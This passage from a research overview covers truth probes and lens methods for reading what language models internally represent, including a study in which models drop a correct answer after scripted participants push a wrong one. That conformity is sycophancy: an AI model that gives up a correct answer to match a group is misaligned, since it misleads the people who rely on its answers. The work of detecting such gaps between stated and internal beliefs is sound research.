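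The researchers inserted this conversation as if Gemma had written it, but a conversation that Gemma did help to write gave similar results. In a staged argument between two models about whether they were conscious, the readings switched depending on which side was speaking. Lampinen and colleagues interpret this as role-play rather than a lasting change in the model's knowledge.

Stories had much less effect. After the model read a science-fiction story about a civilization inside the sun, probe readings for questions about it hardly changed. This counts against the idea that a probe measures only coherence (how well a claim fits the preceding text), since the claim that such a civilization exists fits the story well. The readings apparently depend on whether the prompt presents the claim as fiction or as something the model has maintained. An inserted statement falls between the two, because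 it is neither labelled as fiction nor said by the model.

These results seem to conflict with the success of von Klinski and colleagues' probe. Both groups used training examples with deliberately wrong answers, and both tested Gemma 3 27B. But the role-play in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* lasted only one question and answer, while the conversations that reversed the readings were longer. The groups also took their readings at different tokens. Testing the newer probe on the chakra conversation would help show whether its training data solved the problem or its original test was easier.

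A researcher can guard against a faulty probe by scoring several sentences with and without the inserted statement "The capital of Slovenia is Lima" in the prompt.

| Sentence to score | What a change in its score would suggest |
|---|---|
| The capital of Slovenia is Lima. | The statement affected how the model represents the claim. |
| The capital of Slovenia is Ljubljana. | A fall suggests that the statement also displaced the remembered fact. |
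| The capital of Slovenia is not Lima. | A rise along with the first sentence suggests that the probe ignores "not". |
| The capital of Norway is Lima. | A rise suggests that mentioning Lima is enough. |
| The capital of Norway is Oslo. | A fall suggests that the prompt has disturbed the probe. |

### Premises that remain after the answer changes

Researchers can also look for a fact that the model needs for its original answer but never states. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) used questions with a hidden middle step, such as one asking for the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is. To reach "Madrid", a model has to identify Spain, which nobody in the conversation mentions. After the model answered correctly, three scripted participants gave the same wrong answer, and the model answered again.

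They chose this design after a more direct method failed. In a multiple-choice test, a coordinator told models which letter to report, regardless of their own answer. Reading the activations at the point where the models stated the letter did not recover their original choice in any of 1,000 cases. Activations there may mostly reflect what the model is about to say.

To look for the hidden step, Ni and Zou used a Jacobian lens, which estimates the words a layer's activity is leading the model towards. It multiplies the layer's activations by the average effect that a change in that layer has on the final layer, then converts the result into a ranking of all tokens. Unlike a truth probe, it doesn't need true and false examples. The table shows how much more often "Spain" was among the top 100 tokens than an unrelated country or city. A score of 1 would mean that "Spain" was always among them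 and the unrelated place never was. The scores cover only models that had adopted the wrong answer.

| Model | Adopted the wrong answer | Reading for the original premise | Reading with the model's first answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

In three of the four models, the original premise was still clearly present when the model gave the group's answer. In Llama, it appeared clearly only when the researchers hid the model's first answer, so the models could work the premise out again from the question without reading it back from what they had said earlier.

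A model could correctly identify the country as Spain and still accept a false claim about its capital, so a representation of Spain does not show that the model still takes Madrid to be the answer. The readings also included the premise behind the group's answer, such as Italy for "Rome", so they do not show that the model internally favored its first answer over the group's.

Ni and Zou tested whether the original premise could still lead to the original answer in models that had stopped giving that answer. They did this by strengthening the direction for the premise. At the best strength, the original answer became the most likely one in 41 per cent of cases in the smaller Qwen model, compared with 8 per cent when they strengthened an unrelated premise. In the larger Qwen model the figures were 19 and 9 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The method did not work in Gemma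 or Llama. Directly strengthening the original answer worked in all four models, so the technique itself can work in Gemma and Llama, but intervening at a single point may miss the way they use the premise.

A low reading is not evidence that a model has been persuaded. When a coordinator ordered the models to give a particular wrong answer, the reading for the original premise fell to 0.25 in the smaller Qwen model and 0.04 or less in the others. A model told what to write may not need to work out its own answer, so the premise can disappear without any persuasion.
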